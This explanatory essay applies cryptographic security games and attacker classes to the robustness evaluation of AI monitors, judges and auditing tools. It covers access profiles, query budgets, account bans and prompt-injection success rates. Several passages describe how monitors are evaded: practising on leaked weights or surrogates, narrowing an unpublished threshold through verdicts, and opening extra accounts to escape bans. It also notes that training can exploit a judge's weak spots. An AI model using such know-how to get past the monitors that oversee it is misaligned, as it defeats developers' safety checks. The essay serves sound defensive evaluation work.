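# Specifying attacker access when evaluating the robustness of AI monitors and judges

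## Monitors, judges and how cryptography describes attackers

Oversight components are the parts of an AI system that check other parts of it. Developers rely on them because nobody can read all the inputs and outputs of a widely used model. An oversight component is robust if it keeps working when somebody tries to make it fail, and how much that robustness is worth depends heavily on what the attacker can do. An attacker who can watch the component's verdicts for a month, or who has a copy of it, is much stronger than a stranger who sends one message and never learns what happened to it. Cryptographers have had to state such differences exactly for about half a century, so their vocabulary is the natural place to start.

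### What oversight components do

A monitor flags or blocks inputs, outputs or internal states that break a policy. For example, a company might put a small classifier in front of its chatbot to score each incoming message between 0 and 1, and refuse any message that scores above 0.8 as a likely request for help with a nerve agent. This monitor can fail by blocking a chemistry student's homework question or by letting a real request through. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones, so researchers usually fix the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor wrongly flags, and then measure the evasion rate, the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag at that setting. A monitor that flags 1 in 1,000 harmless messages and misses 5 in 100 harmful ones has an evasion rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With a million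 harmless messages a day, that false-positive rate produces a thousand false alarms a day.

A judge is a language model that scores or ranks outputs. A developer might have it pick the more accurate of two summaries for each of fifty thousand news articles, which would take human readers months. The judge fails when it gives an output a score it doesn't deserve, for example by preferring a longer, more confident summary that contains an invented quotation. If the scores are used only to rank models, such errors make the ranking wrong. They do more damage when the scores are used for training, because training then pushes the model towards whatever the judge overrates. This can happen without a human attacker, since a training process that tries many outputs and reinforces the high-scoring ones can find a judge's weak spots about as well as a person looking for them.

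An auditing tool helps people examine a whole model, usually before release. One example is a program that searches a model's internal states for signs of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The tool fails if it misses a backdoor. That backdoor then ships with every copy of the model, whereas a monitor's miss affects one conversation.

An error rate on a fixed set of cases leaves much unknown about each of these components. The people who wrote last year's harmful messages had probably never seen this monitor's verdicts, so the 5% above is weak evidence of how the monitor would do against someone who has seen ten thousand of them.

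### How cryptographers came to name the attacker

For a long time, people also judged encryption schemes by whether anyone had broken them yet. An encryption scheme turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext, and whoever holds the right key can turn it back. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, describes cryptography before 1982 as consisting of schemes and attacks, where the only reason to trust a scheme was that smart people had failed to find an attack on it.

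In *New Directions in Cryptography*, the paper that made public-key encryption known, Diffie and Hellman (1976) wrote that anyone who wants to assess a cryptographic system must first classify the threats it will face. The field still lacked a mathematical definition of what it means to withstand a threat, which Goldwasser and Micali (1982) supplied in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*. They wanted a scheme in which an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and has the ciphertext can learn nothing about the message, and they stated that goal as a definition that a scheme could be proved to meet.

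Such a definition is harder to write than it looks. In their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023), Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell require that the adversary can't compute any function of the plaintext from the ciphertext, and they show why the weaker definitions students tend to propose fail. If encryption only has to stop adversaries from finding the key, a scheme that ignores the key and prints the message unchanged counts as secure. If it only has to stop them from recovering the whole message, a scheme can reveal 90% of an employment contract, and the salary may well be in that 90%. If it has to stop them from recovering any single character, the ciphertext can still reveal whether the salary is above or below $100,000.

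Even this definition is incomplete, since it describes the break but not the attacker. In Katz and Lindell's full form, a scheme is secure for a task if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". Power covers what the attacker can see and request and how much computing they can do, but not their strategy. The person writing the definition may assume that an attacker can't obtain decryptions, but may not assume how the attacker will use the access they have, because nobody can foresee every strategy. For the same reason, a list of known attacks can't replace a statement of the attacker's access.

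The statement of access can still be wrong. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes with valid proofs that engineers implemented on smart cards. An adversary could work out the key by measuring how the card's power consumption changed during encryption. The proofs were correct, but they used a definition in which the attacker reads ciphertexts, while the real attacker could also measure power. Because the definition specified the attacker's access, engineers could identify exactly what was missing and respond by adding power readings to that access or by shielding the card.

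### Five classes of attacker

Diffie and Hellman described three classes of attack on encryption, and theorists later added two stronger ones. In order of increasing access:

- In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker sees scrambled messages and nothing else, as a wiretapper would. General knowledge of the language still helps. Diffie and Hellman mention that the letter e makes up 13% of English text and that letters tend to begin "Dear Sir:". They regard any system that falls to this attack as totally insecure.
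- In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also has some plaintexts together with their ciphertexts. This happens easily. A company encrypts its quarterly earnings and publishes them two weeks later, and an eavesdropper who kept the ciphertext now has a matching pair.
- In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks messages and gets to see their encryptions. Diffie and Hellman give the example of a business proposal that a competitor enciphers and forwards to headquarters. Their military example is a radar that sends a challenge to an aircraft, which encrypts the challenge and sends it back to show that it is friendly. While the aircraft is over enemy territory, the enemy can send it challenges too.
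- In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also have ciphertexts of their own choosing decrypted, but only until the ciphertext they really want to read arrives. Cryptographers nicknamed this the lunchtime attack, after the colleague who sits down at an unattended machine.
- In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, the decryptions continue after the target ciphertext has arrived, so that each request can depend on the target and on all the earlier answers. The attacker may submit anything except the target itself.

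Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, credit Naor and Yung with formalising the lunchtime attack and Rackoff and Simon with formalising the adaptive one. They admit that the adaptive attack looks contrived, because it assumes someone would decrypt everything for an adversary except the one message that matters. But they argue that protocols for exchanging session keys create roughly this situation, and that a scheme engineers will build into many larger systems should remain secure in settings its designers never considered.

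In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that a widely used encryption standard, RSA PKCS #1, fails even against the lunchtime attacker. Bellare and colleagues cite the result as a warning against assuming more than anyone has demonstrated. His attack needed only a server whose replies revealed whether the decrypted text had the right format. With enough of these yes-or-no answers, an attacker could decrypt a message.

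### The chosen-plaintext game, step by step

Cryptographers describe each class of attacker with a security game, a precisely stated contest with a condition for winning. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) builds such games for AI systems, but security games are easiest to understand in cryptography, where they began. The game below follows Dan Boneh and Victor Shoup's textbook chapter *Public key encryption*. In public-key encryption, anyone may know the key that encrypts, but only the recipient knows the key that decrypts. A challenger plays the defender in the game.

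1. The challenger generates a public key and a secret key, gives the attacker the public one and keeps the secret one.
2. The attacker encrypts as many messages as they like, then picks two different messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁, and hands both to the challenger.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to get a bit b, which is 0 or 1, encrypts the message m_b, and returns the ciphertext. This ciphertext is the challenge.
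4. The attacker studies the challenge and can go on encrypting other messages for comparison.
5. The attacker announces 0 or 1, and wins if the announcement equals b.

An attacker who ignores the ciphertext and guesses will win half the time. The measure of success is therefore the distance from one half:

advantage = | Pr[attacker names b correctly] − 1/2 |

A blind guesser has advantage 0. An attacker who is right 60% of the time has advantage 0.1, and one who is always right has 0.5, the maximum. The vertical bars are there because an attacker who is always wrong has also learned everything about b and need only reverse the answer, as Albrecht, in *Definitions!*, a set of university lecture slides, points out. (Some textbooks report double this number, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1.)

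Letting the attacker choose both messages makes the game strict. With the earlier scheme that leaks whether a salary is above $100,000, the attacker submits one contract with a salary of $90,000 and another with $110,000, looks at the leak, and wins every time. The same attack works for any other fact that a ciphertext might leak, provided the attacker can compute that fact and so pick two messages that differ in it. The messages must be of equal length because a ciphertext normally shows roughly how long its message is, which would otherwise give the attacker a trivial win.

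The game also rules out deterministic public-key encryption, in which the same message always gives the same ciphertext. The attacker can encrypt m₀ with the public key, compare the result with the challenge, and learn b for certain. Boneh and Shoup conclude that any public-key scheme that passes must use fresh randomness each time it encrypts. Albrecht illustrates the same problem in a system where the two parties share a secret key. Alice is asked, unencrypted, whether she likes pizza and whether she wants to commit crimes, and she sends the same encrypted reply to both questions. An eavesdropper who can't decrypt the replies still knows that she gave the same answer twice.

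A scheme counts as secure in this game if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage. In the asymptotic definitions, an attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the key, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. In the concrete versions, a designer states a number of computing steps and a maximum advantage. For scale, Albrecht calculates that all the ARM processors in existence in 2020, about 190 billion, would perform roughly 2¹⁰⁰ operations if they ran at 2 gigahertz for a century. Rogaway prefers the concrete version because it lets the user of a scheme decide how much advantage is too much.

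An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability at most p, then the probability that at least one of m attempts succeeds is at most m times p. This bound is still negligible (about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴) after a million attempts when p is 2⁻⁶⁴, but when p is 1 in 1,000 it reaches 1 after a thousand attempts and so guarantees nothing.

The stronger classes use the same game but also let the attacker send ciphertexts to the challenger for decryption. A lunchtime attacker may do this before step 3, and an adaptive attacker may also do it afterward, except with the challenge ciphertext. Other goals need a different benchmark. Shoup (2004) describes the general pattern as an event whose probability must stay very close to a target, typically 0 or 1/2. A target of 1/2 fits guessing a coin toss, and 0 would fit an attacker trying to forge a signature.

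### Kerckhoffs's principle

The game deliberately gives the attacker the full description of the encryption algorithm. Cryptographers still follow the second of six requirements for military ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) restates it in modern terms: security must rest on the choice of key alone, and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon expressed the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

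Katz and Lindell defend Kerckhoffs's principle on practical grounds. A key of a hundred bits is easier to guard than a program thousands of times as long, which insiders can leak and outsiders can reverse-engineer. A leaked key is also easier to replace than a leaked algorithm, which requires new software for everybody. A large organisation can also give all its staff the same program with different keys. Katz and Lindell go further than Kerckhoffs and want designers to publish their algorithms, so that outside experts can look for flaws before criminals do.

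The principle allows keeping the mechanism secret as an extra precaution, but security must not depend on that secrecy. This is a problem for anyone who builds monitors, because a typical classifier has nothing that corresponds to a key. Its weights and training data are all part of the mechanism, and if they leak, the developer can't just generate a new key and has to train a replacement.

### One scheme against two attackers

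Security against one class of attacker doesn't guarantee even partial security against the next. ElGamal encryption, a public-key scheme from the 1980s, is an example, and we can demonstrate it with numbers small enough to check by hand.

All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6 and 12, and then they repeat. These eleven numbers form the subgroup generated by 2, and every message has to be one of them. The recipient picks 6 as the secret key, computes 2⁶ = 64, and publishes the remainder, 18, as the public key.

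LibreTexts' *ElGamal Encryption* gives the general recipe, which produces a ciphertext with two parts. To send the message 3, the sender picks a random number, here also 3. The first part is 2³ = 8. For the second part, the sender raises the public key, 18, to the same random power and takes the remainder after dividing by 23, which gives a mask of 13. Multiplying the message by the mask gives 3 × 13 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 16. The ciphertext is (8, 16).

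The recipient rebuilds the mask by raising the first part, 8, to the power of the secret key, 6, which also leaves 13 modulo 23. Removing the mask means dividing by 13, which is the same as multiplying by 16 modulo 23, because 13 × 16 = 208 is one more than a multiple of 23. Multiplying the second part, 16, by 16 gives 256, which leaves 3, the message.

Now suppose an attacker intercepts (8, 16) without knowing the secret key, the random number or the message. They double the second part, 2 × 16 = 32, which leaves 9, and send on (8, 9). The recipient decrypts as before: 9 × 16 = 144, which leaves 6, twice the original message. In a sealed-bid auction, a rival could use this to outbid someone without reading their bid.

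In the game, the same alteration lets an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacker win every time. Say the attacker submits the messages 3 and 4 and gets back the challenge (8, 16). The attacker may not request the decryption of (8, 16), but may request that of (8, 9), because it is a different ciphertext. The answer is 6, which the attacker halves to get 3, the first message. Had the challenger encrypted 4, the answer would have been 8. The attacker therefore has an advantage of 0.5 after a single decryption request.

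Larger numbers don't stop this attacker, since doubling works the same way at any size, but they do protect against a chosen-plaintext attacker. With 23 as the modulus, anybody can go through the list of eleven powers and find that 18 is 2⁶, which reveals the secret key. Real systems of this type use a modulus of 2,048 bits or more, a number of over 600 digits, and no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the secret key from the public one in a reasonable time.

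The security proof needs slightly more than that. It relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is that someone who sees the public key and the first part of a ciphertext cannot efficiently tell the true mask from a random member of the subgroup. Suppose an efficient attacker could win the chosen-plaintext game 60% of the time. If a random member of the subgroup replaced the mask, the masked message would also be a random member and contain no information about b, so the attacker would win only 50% of the time. The difference in success rates would provide an efficient way to tell the two kinds of mask apart, which contradicts the assumption. So no such attacker exists if the assumption is true. Nobody has proved it, but nobody has found an efficient way to break it on ordinary computers for well-chosen large groups.

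Whether ElGamal is secure therefore depends on whether the attacker can get anything decrypted. Bellare and colleagues proved that this kind of gap is general. Security against an adaptive attacker implies security against the weaker classes, but security against a weaker class does not imply security against a stronger one. For each implication that fails, they construct a scheme that provably meets the weaker notion but not the stronger one, assuming only that the weaker notion is achievable. They also showed that a scheme that hides its messages from an adaptive attacker resists tampering of the doubling kind by the same attacker. Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup had by then published an efficient scheme that reaches this level of security, which gave a practical fix for ElGamal's weakness.

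The five named levels of attacker access can be divided further. In *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Phan and Pointcheval (2004) counted decryption requests separately before and after the challenge arrives. For any m and n, they constructed a scheme that stays secure if the attacker makes at most m requests before the challenge or at most n after it, with no limit on the other count. An attacker who makes m + 1 requests before and n + 1 after can break it. The construction is artificial and assumes that fully secure schemes exist, but it means that "the attacker can make queries" is an incomplete description without the number and timing of those queries.

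A designer does not always need to defend against the strongest attacker. Katz and Lindell allow that a weaker scheme may be the better choice if it runs faster and is adequate for the application. Diffie and Hellman recommend testing against the more formidable threats when certifying a system for general use, partly because these make weak systems easier to rule out. Either way, the designer has to say which attacker they have in mind. A cryptographer could not prove or refute "ElGamal is secure", because the statement doesn't specify an attacker. Reports on AI monitors and judges often make the same omission. They might give an evasion rate of 5% without saying whether the people behind the harmful messages could see verdicts, how many tries they had, or whether they had a copy of the monitor to practise on.

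## A definition of security that names the attacker's access

Machine-learning researchers have warned about this omission for years. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model (assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities) as part of the defence. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is hard to test fairly. The defender can dismiss any successful attack by saying the attacker had too much access, and a critic can count any successful attack against the claim, even if the attacker switched the defence off.

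A threat model written in ordinary prose can leave a lot unspecified. The security game that Villa and colleagues wrote for AI systems leaves less unspecified, because nobody can play it without first listing what the attacker may see and do.

### A security game for AI systems

Villa and colleagues describe chatbots, classifiers and agents using the same two phases. The first phase, LEARN, turns data into a model, possibly over several rounds. For example, pre-training might be the first round and fine-tuning the second. The second phase, INFER, takes a prompt, a context and the model, and returns a result. The prompt comes from the user, and the context is everything else the application supplies, such as the developer's instructions, a retrieved web page or a tool's output.

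A predicate φ, a function that returns true or false, determines whether a given prompt, context and result are acceptable together. It can combine several requirements. For example, if an assistant is asked about the next meeting and replies that it is the one after the current meeting, the answer is correct and harmless, but a φ that also requires usefulness would return false. Villa and colleagues state that nobody can implement φ as a program, and their definition uses it as an ideal standard.

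Four flags describe the attacker's access:

- With see_model, the attacker can look at the model that comes out of learning.
- With inject_learn, the attacker can replace the data that goes into learning.
- With inject_infer, the attacker can choose the context as well as the prompt.
- With black_box, the attacker can run INFER on inputs of their choice before making the attempt that counts.

The game then goes as follows.

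1. In each round of learning, the system collects its data. An attacker with the right flags for that round may look at the model so far and swap the data for their own. LEARN then updates the model.
2. After the last round, the attacker receives the finished model if see_model allows it, and may query it if black_box allows it.
3. The attacker chooses a prompt and a context. If inject_infer is off, the game throws the context away.
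4. The system runs INFER, and the attacker wins if φ rejects the result.
5. A further predicate, ψ, cancels trivial wins. Someone who rewrote all the training data to teach the model that elephants can fly doesn't win by asking whether elephants can fly.

A system that sometimes fails without any attacker needs a different benchmark from the coin toss in encryption. Villa and colleagues call a system p-complete if it gives acceptable results with probability at least p when nobody interferes, and they measure the attacker against the remaining failures:

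advantage = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

If p is 0.97 and an attacker who has seen the model wins 30% of the time, the advantage is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. The system is secure for a given set of flags if no efficient attacker with those flags has an advantage above a stated ε.

This baseline is stricter than an ordinary error rate. The prompts and contexts in the definition of p may come from any efficient algorithm that knows the data source but not the model, including one that picks the most awkward prompts it can. An attacker whose only flag is inject_infer is limited to such algorithms, so it has no advantage by definition. The advantage therefore measures how much an attacker gains by seeing, querying or poisoning the model, compared with submitting prompts without knowing the model. However, p is very hard to know because it has to cover every way these algorithms could choose prompts,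 while a benchmark score covers only one.

Villa and colleagues do not cover attackers who can see only part of the model's internals. They define security as protection against malicious actors other than the model itself. The black_box flag is either on or off, and the only limit on queries is that the attacker must be efficient.

### The same game for a monitor

The framework includes systems that answer only "accept" or "reject", so a monitor is a special case. But φ counts wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance as the same failure, even though blocking a homework question does much less harm than letting a nerve-agent recipe through. The following adaptation, which does not appear in the paper, distinguishes the two errors.

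1. The defender trains the monitor and sets its threshold so that it flags at most a chosen share, say 1%, of a sample of harmless cases that the attacker has had no hand in.
2. The attacker receives an access profile, the full statement of what they can read, change and query, and prepares within its limits.
3. The attacker submits a case, which consists of an input and the model's response to it.
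4. The attacker wins if the case is harmful and the monitor does not flag it.

Without the first step, the defender could win by flagging everything. The requirement that the case be harmful matters just as much, because a disguise that gets a request past the monitor can also make the answer too poor to cause harm.

A natural baseline is the evasion rate among people who write harmful requests without thinking about the monitor. Suppose this rate is 5% for one monitor and rises to 45% against an attacker with a certain profile. For a second monitor, it rises from 30% to 50%. The attacker's advantage is 0.40 against the first monitor and 0.20 against the second, yet the second monitor misses more in both cases, so a report needs to give both rates, not just the difference.

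Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, found the same problem with image classifiers, where a raw success rate makes an attack look good if the classifier was already poor. They proposed squaring the attack's success rate and subtracting the square of the classifier's error rate on untouched images. In one of the papers they compared, an attack fooled a classifier on 95.56% of images, and the classifier's error rate on untouched images was 24.39%. The score is 0.9556² − 0.2439² = 0.854, compared with 0.712 for a plain difference. Squaring has no obvious probabilistic meaning, so the two underlying rates are again more informative than the score.

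The evasion rate also depends on which attempts go into the denominator. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) counts evasion only among harmful responses. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts, the model refuses 800 and gives harmful answers to 200, of which the monitor misses 150. The monitor's evasion rate is 75%, but only 15% of attempts get past both the model and the monitor.

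For a judge, the attacker wins with an output that gets a much better score than it deserves. The evaluator has to define "much" in advance, for example as three points on a ten-point scale, and name the standard for the deserved score, such as the average rating from a panel of careful readers. A summary that the panel rates 4 and the judge rates 8 is then a win for the attacker. If the judge compares two outputs, the attacker wins when the judge prefers the worse one. The baseline is how often the judge makes such mistakes on outputs that nobody has tuned to get a favorable judgment.

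### What goes into an access profile

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes what an attacker knows from what they can alter, and observes that research often treats each kind of access as either present or absent. But many kinds of access vary in amount, and an attacker profile for an oversight component should state how much of each the attacker has.

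- Reading ranges from nothing at all, through a published description of the monitor, to a surrogate (a stand-in that the attacker can test in private), the activations of the running system and finally its weights.
- Changes may be limited to the attacker's own messages, or may extend to documents that the model retrieves, the training data, the activations or the deployed weights.
- Feedback may be absent, a bare verdict or a numerical score. An attacker who learns that a message scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80 knows that it nearly passed, which a refusal alone would not reveal.
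- The query budget is the number of times the attacker can get that feedback.
- Computing power limits what the attacker can do in private. Cryptographers count steps, but money is often the more practical unit here, and *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* wants cost to become a dimension of its own in security assessments.
- Timing records when the attacker has each kind of access. Someone who copied a monitor in March has only a surrogate once the developer retrains it in June.

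Timing matters for monitors for the same reason it matters for decryption requests. Phan and Pointcheval describe a realistic attacker who starts only after learning that a particular ciphertext is important. Similarly, a monitor's attacker may take no interest in it until they have one specific request to get through, and then have an afternoon rather than a year to find a way past it.

Aremu and colleagues describe their attacker in nearly this much detail. The attacker knows the base model, the monitoring algorithm and the distribution from which the defender draws a secret key, but not the key. They can query the deployed language model as often as they like and have unlimited computing power. They can't query the deployed monitor and never see its verdicts.

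### Queries to the model and queries to the monitor

"Query access" is ambiguous unless it names the system being queried. In the last two sentences of that description, the attacker has unlimited queries to the model but none to its monitor, and "black-box access" could describe either condition.

What the operator does with a flag determines whether the two kinds of query differ in practice. If the service withholds flagged answers, every query to the model also reveals the monitor's verdict, although the user may not be able to tell the monitor's block from the model's own refusal. If the monitor silently files a report for later review, queries to the model reveal nothing about the monitor. An account ban reveals less than a block but more than a silent report, because it comes late and may cover many messages at once.

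Aremu and colleagues use the same distinction to define an adaptive attacker. Their definition applies to a family of monitors that differ only in their secret key. An attack is adaptive to this family if the attacker queries at least one member while constructing the attack and uses the returned score or decision to create or select attempts. It is non-adaptive if its construction doesn't depend on any member's output. If someone rewords a request twenty times until the model stops refusing, their attack is therefore adaptive to the model but non-adaptive to the monitor.

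They further split adaptive attackers into two types. "No-box" attackers can query only monitors they have built themselves, with keys they chose, while "black-box" attackers can query the deployed monitor. Their paper studies the no-box case.

By this definition, someone who reads a detailed description of a monitor and words a request to suit it, without ever running a copy, is non-adaptive. That seems too narrow for a statement of access, because the person has used knowledge of the monitor. A broader sense that covers both knowledge of the component and feedback from a copy avoids this problem. The narrower definition is still useful because an experimenter can check whether the attack code called a monitor.

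### NIST's capabilities and knowledge levels

The best-known official vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists six capabilities for attackers on predictive systems such as classifiers. Four are training data control, model control, testing data control and source code control. The fifth, query access, is the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions. The sixth, label limit, is a restriction under which an attacker can insert training examples but can't choose their labels. For generative systems, the report lists only training data control, query access, model control and resource control, which is the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will read.

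Attackers also have one of three levels of knowledge. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about it, though they may have query access. Gray-box attacks cover the cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

The scheme gives researchers common names for attacks, as intended, but it is too coarse for claims about monitors for three reasons. It has no separate entry for the oversight component, so "query access" leaves unclear which component answers the queries. "Black-box" covers both an attacker who never sees a verdict and one who collects a million of them. And the definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defences. The attacker described by Aremu and colleagues is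 adaptive but doesn't know the key, so they fit only in the gray-box category, along with many attackers who don't know the monitor exists. Conversely, a researcher can run a white-box attack on a language model using all its weights without considering the classifier behind it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 recent papers on attacking image classifiers and found none in which the attacker used information about a defence.

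### Why the profiles don't form a ladder

One profile includes another if an attacker with the first can do everything the second allows. A budget of 1,000 verdicts includes a budget of 100, and access to the score includes access to the verdict if the attacker knows the threshold. Inclusion is only a partial order, because for many pairs neither profile includes the other. For example, one attacker can insert 500 documents into a monitor's training data but never sees the result, while another has a copy of the finished weights but can't change anything.

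In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's framework for image classifiers, one source of information dominates another if an attacker can efficiently compute the second's output from the first's. The parameters dominate the scores, since an attacker who has the parameters can run the model. The scores dominate the labels, since the label is the class with the highest score. Neither the scores nor the architecture dominates the other, because scores don't reveal the architecture and the architecture without its parameters doesn't yield scores. The sources of scores and labels also track how many queries the attacker has left, so the definition includes the query budget.

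*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of access for external evaluators, each including the ones before it. The highest adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning and full access to the input and output classifiers. Cumulative levels work here because the developer controls all of these and can grant them in any order. An attacker's access may not fit such levels, because it depends on what has leaked or is for sale.

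The most important comparison is between having a monitor's weights and being able to query it. A copy of the weights is more useful to an attacker than any query budget, because the attacker can usually test unlimited messages privately, at no risk, and the operator never sees the failures. According to Aremu and colleagues, if the monitor is public and deterministic, a surrogate is an exact copy, so whatever evades the surrogate also evades the deployed monitor. Public-key encryption gives attackers similar private access. Bellare and colleagues note that their game needs no special provision for chosen-plaintext attacks, because anyone with the public key can encrypt in private. With secret-key encryption, the game has to grant the attacker those encryptions explicitly.

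This changes if the monitor's decisions depend on a secret outside the weights, such as a key, fresh randomness or an unpublished threshold. The copy is then no longer enough to predict what the deployed monitor will do, and neither attacker has strictly more access than the other, because one lacks the secret and the other lacks the weights. An unpublished threshold is a weak secret, since each verdict can halve the range in which it might lie, and ten verdicts could narrow it down to about a thousandth of the scale. It protects a monitor only against people who get almost no feedback, which is one reason some researchers have built monitors with keys.

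Comparisons between defences also depend on the attacker's access. *Trust a Few* (2026) describes research that uses software to find the set of attacker models against which a security protocol's claim holds, then ranks protocols by whether one set contains the other. Often neither set contains the other. Suppose monitor A resists customers with 10,000 verdicts but fails once its weights leak, while monitor B resists attackers who have its weights but fails against anyone who can edit its training data. Which monitor is more robust depends on which attacker is expected. Differences in the attacker's goal can also prevent a ranking. Bellare and colleagues proved that, if encryption schemes achieving each goal exist, some hide messages from a lunchtime attacker without preventing a chosen-plaintext attacker from tampering with them, and others do the reverse.

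### When security at one level implies security at another

If no attacker with profile B evades a monitor more than 10% of the time, and B includes all the access in A, then no attacker with profile A does either, because an attacker with B could ignore the extra access and carry out the same attack. This holds only if the monitor, the threshold and the meaning of "harmful" stay the same, and B comes with enough computing power to do whatever an attacker with A can do.

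The argument needs a bound on every possible attacker, but experiments only measure how well particular attacks did. In the results on undefended ImageNet classifiers that Fenaux and Kerschbaum compiled, an attack that saw only labels succeeded 99.49% of the time, one that saw scores 98.5%, and one that had all the parameters 97.1%. An attack with no access to the target, which relied on its training data and possible architectures, still reached 93.48%. The papers limited changes to the images in different ways, so the small differences between these figures mean little, and they don't show that seeing the parameters is a handicap. Each figure is a lower bound on what the best attacker could do, and a lower bound for a strong access profile doesn't limit what an attacker with a weaker one could achieve. If a team tests a monitor with a clumsy white-box attack and gets an evasion rate of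 10%, an ordinary customer might still evade it more often.

Successful attacks carry over in the opposite direction. An attack that works with little access also works with more, so it is more informative to report the least access the attack needs, as *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) recommends. The paper adds that an attacker may have to adapt the technique when the stronger access comes through a different part of the system. A defender's claim is more informative when it names the strongest access profile it covers.

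Security against a weaker attacker occasionally implies security against a stronger one, if something restricts how the stronger one may behave. *Clever Arbiters Versus Malicious Adversaries* compares attackers who only know some inputs to a cryptographic system with attackers who choose them, but requires the chosen inputs to be indistinguishable from ordinary ones. For systems built on secret-key tools such as symmetric encryption, the two kinds of security are equivalent, unless the difference between them could be used to build public-key encryption. The restriction resembles a rule that bans every customer whose messages look unusual. The proof doesn't cover classifiers, though, and a classifier may miss harmful requests that look ordinary.

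### What a query limit is worth

Say that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, independently of the others. All of m attempts fail with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself m times, so

Pr[at least one success in m attempts] = 1 − 0.95ᵐ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 40% in 10 attempts and 99.4% in 100. It passes 50% at 14 attempts. To keep it below 1% over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01%, which is 500 times lower. A 5% rate can therefore describe a fairly safe system or a nearly useless one, depending on the query limit.

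Bans can impose such a limit. Suppose that each attempt still succeeds with probability 0.05, that the monitor flags it with probability 0.20, and that otherwise the model refuses and the attacker can try again. If the first flag closes the account, the chance of a success before the ban is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%, even if the attacker would keep trying indefinitely. Aremu and colleagues use an even stricter rule in their definition, where the attacker wins or loses on the first harmful response.

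But someone who can open ten accounts gets back to 89%. The limit that counts is then the number of accounts, and so the price of a phone number or a stolen credit card. Bans also do nothing about attempts that the attacker makes on a private copy, and they hit harmless users. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one flag. If the operator waits for a fifth flag, only about 0.4% of such users lose their accounts, but the attacker's chance per account rises from 20% to 67%. (This assumes that false alarms are independent. They probably cluster on people like chemistry teachers, who would fare worse.)

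Attempts are rarely independent either. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested how often malicious instructions hidden in a text could hijack Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The gap is probably because some targets are easy to hijack while others resist almost every attack, so most of the later attempts are against the hard ones. VentureBeat's figures for the next version, Opus 4.6, are even further from what independent attempts would give. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, whereas independent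 attempts would have reached 86% after only ten. In a coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. These tests concern a model and its safeguards together rather than a monitor alone, but the same arithmetic applies to monitors.

Correlation can also help the attacker. If the attacker learns from each verdict, later attempts are more likely to succeed, and the overall success rate can exceed what independence predicts. An evaluator can't work out either case from the success rate for a single attempt, so they have to measure success at the attacker's actual budget.

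Stating the attacker's budget isn't enough if the reported success rate doesn't account for it. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment against Opus 4.5 in a web browser and reported that 1.4% of attempts succeeded with its improved safeguards. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in a given environment. The share of environments with at least one success could be anything from a few percent to all of them, depending on how the successes cluster.

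Even a formal guarantee can omit the attacker's budget. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines security for an AI agent with a monitor by comparing it with a reference system that has the same monitor. Anything the agent can leak, the reference system must also be able to leak, though perhaps in response to a different input. The guarantee covers what can leak over all inputs, but it doesn't limit what leaks in a single query or session, or within a given budget.

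### Four attackers

The table gives typical profiles for four attackers on a monitored language model. Details vary between services.

| Attacker | Reads | Changes | Feedback | Attempts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Public descriptions, perhaps a surrogate | Their own messages | The model's replies and any visible blocks | Limited by rate caps and accounts | After release |
| Supplier of weights | The weights they supply | Those weights | Usually none after delivery | Unlimited in private | Before release |
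| Third party whose text the model reads | Public descriptions | A web page, email or document | Little, such as whether an agent followed a link | Limited by how often a model reads the text | After release |
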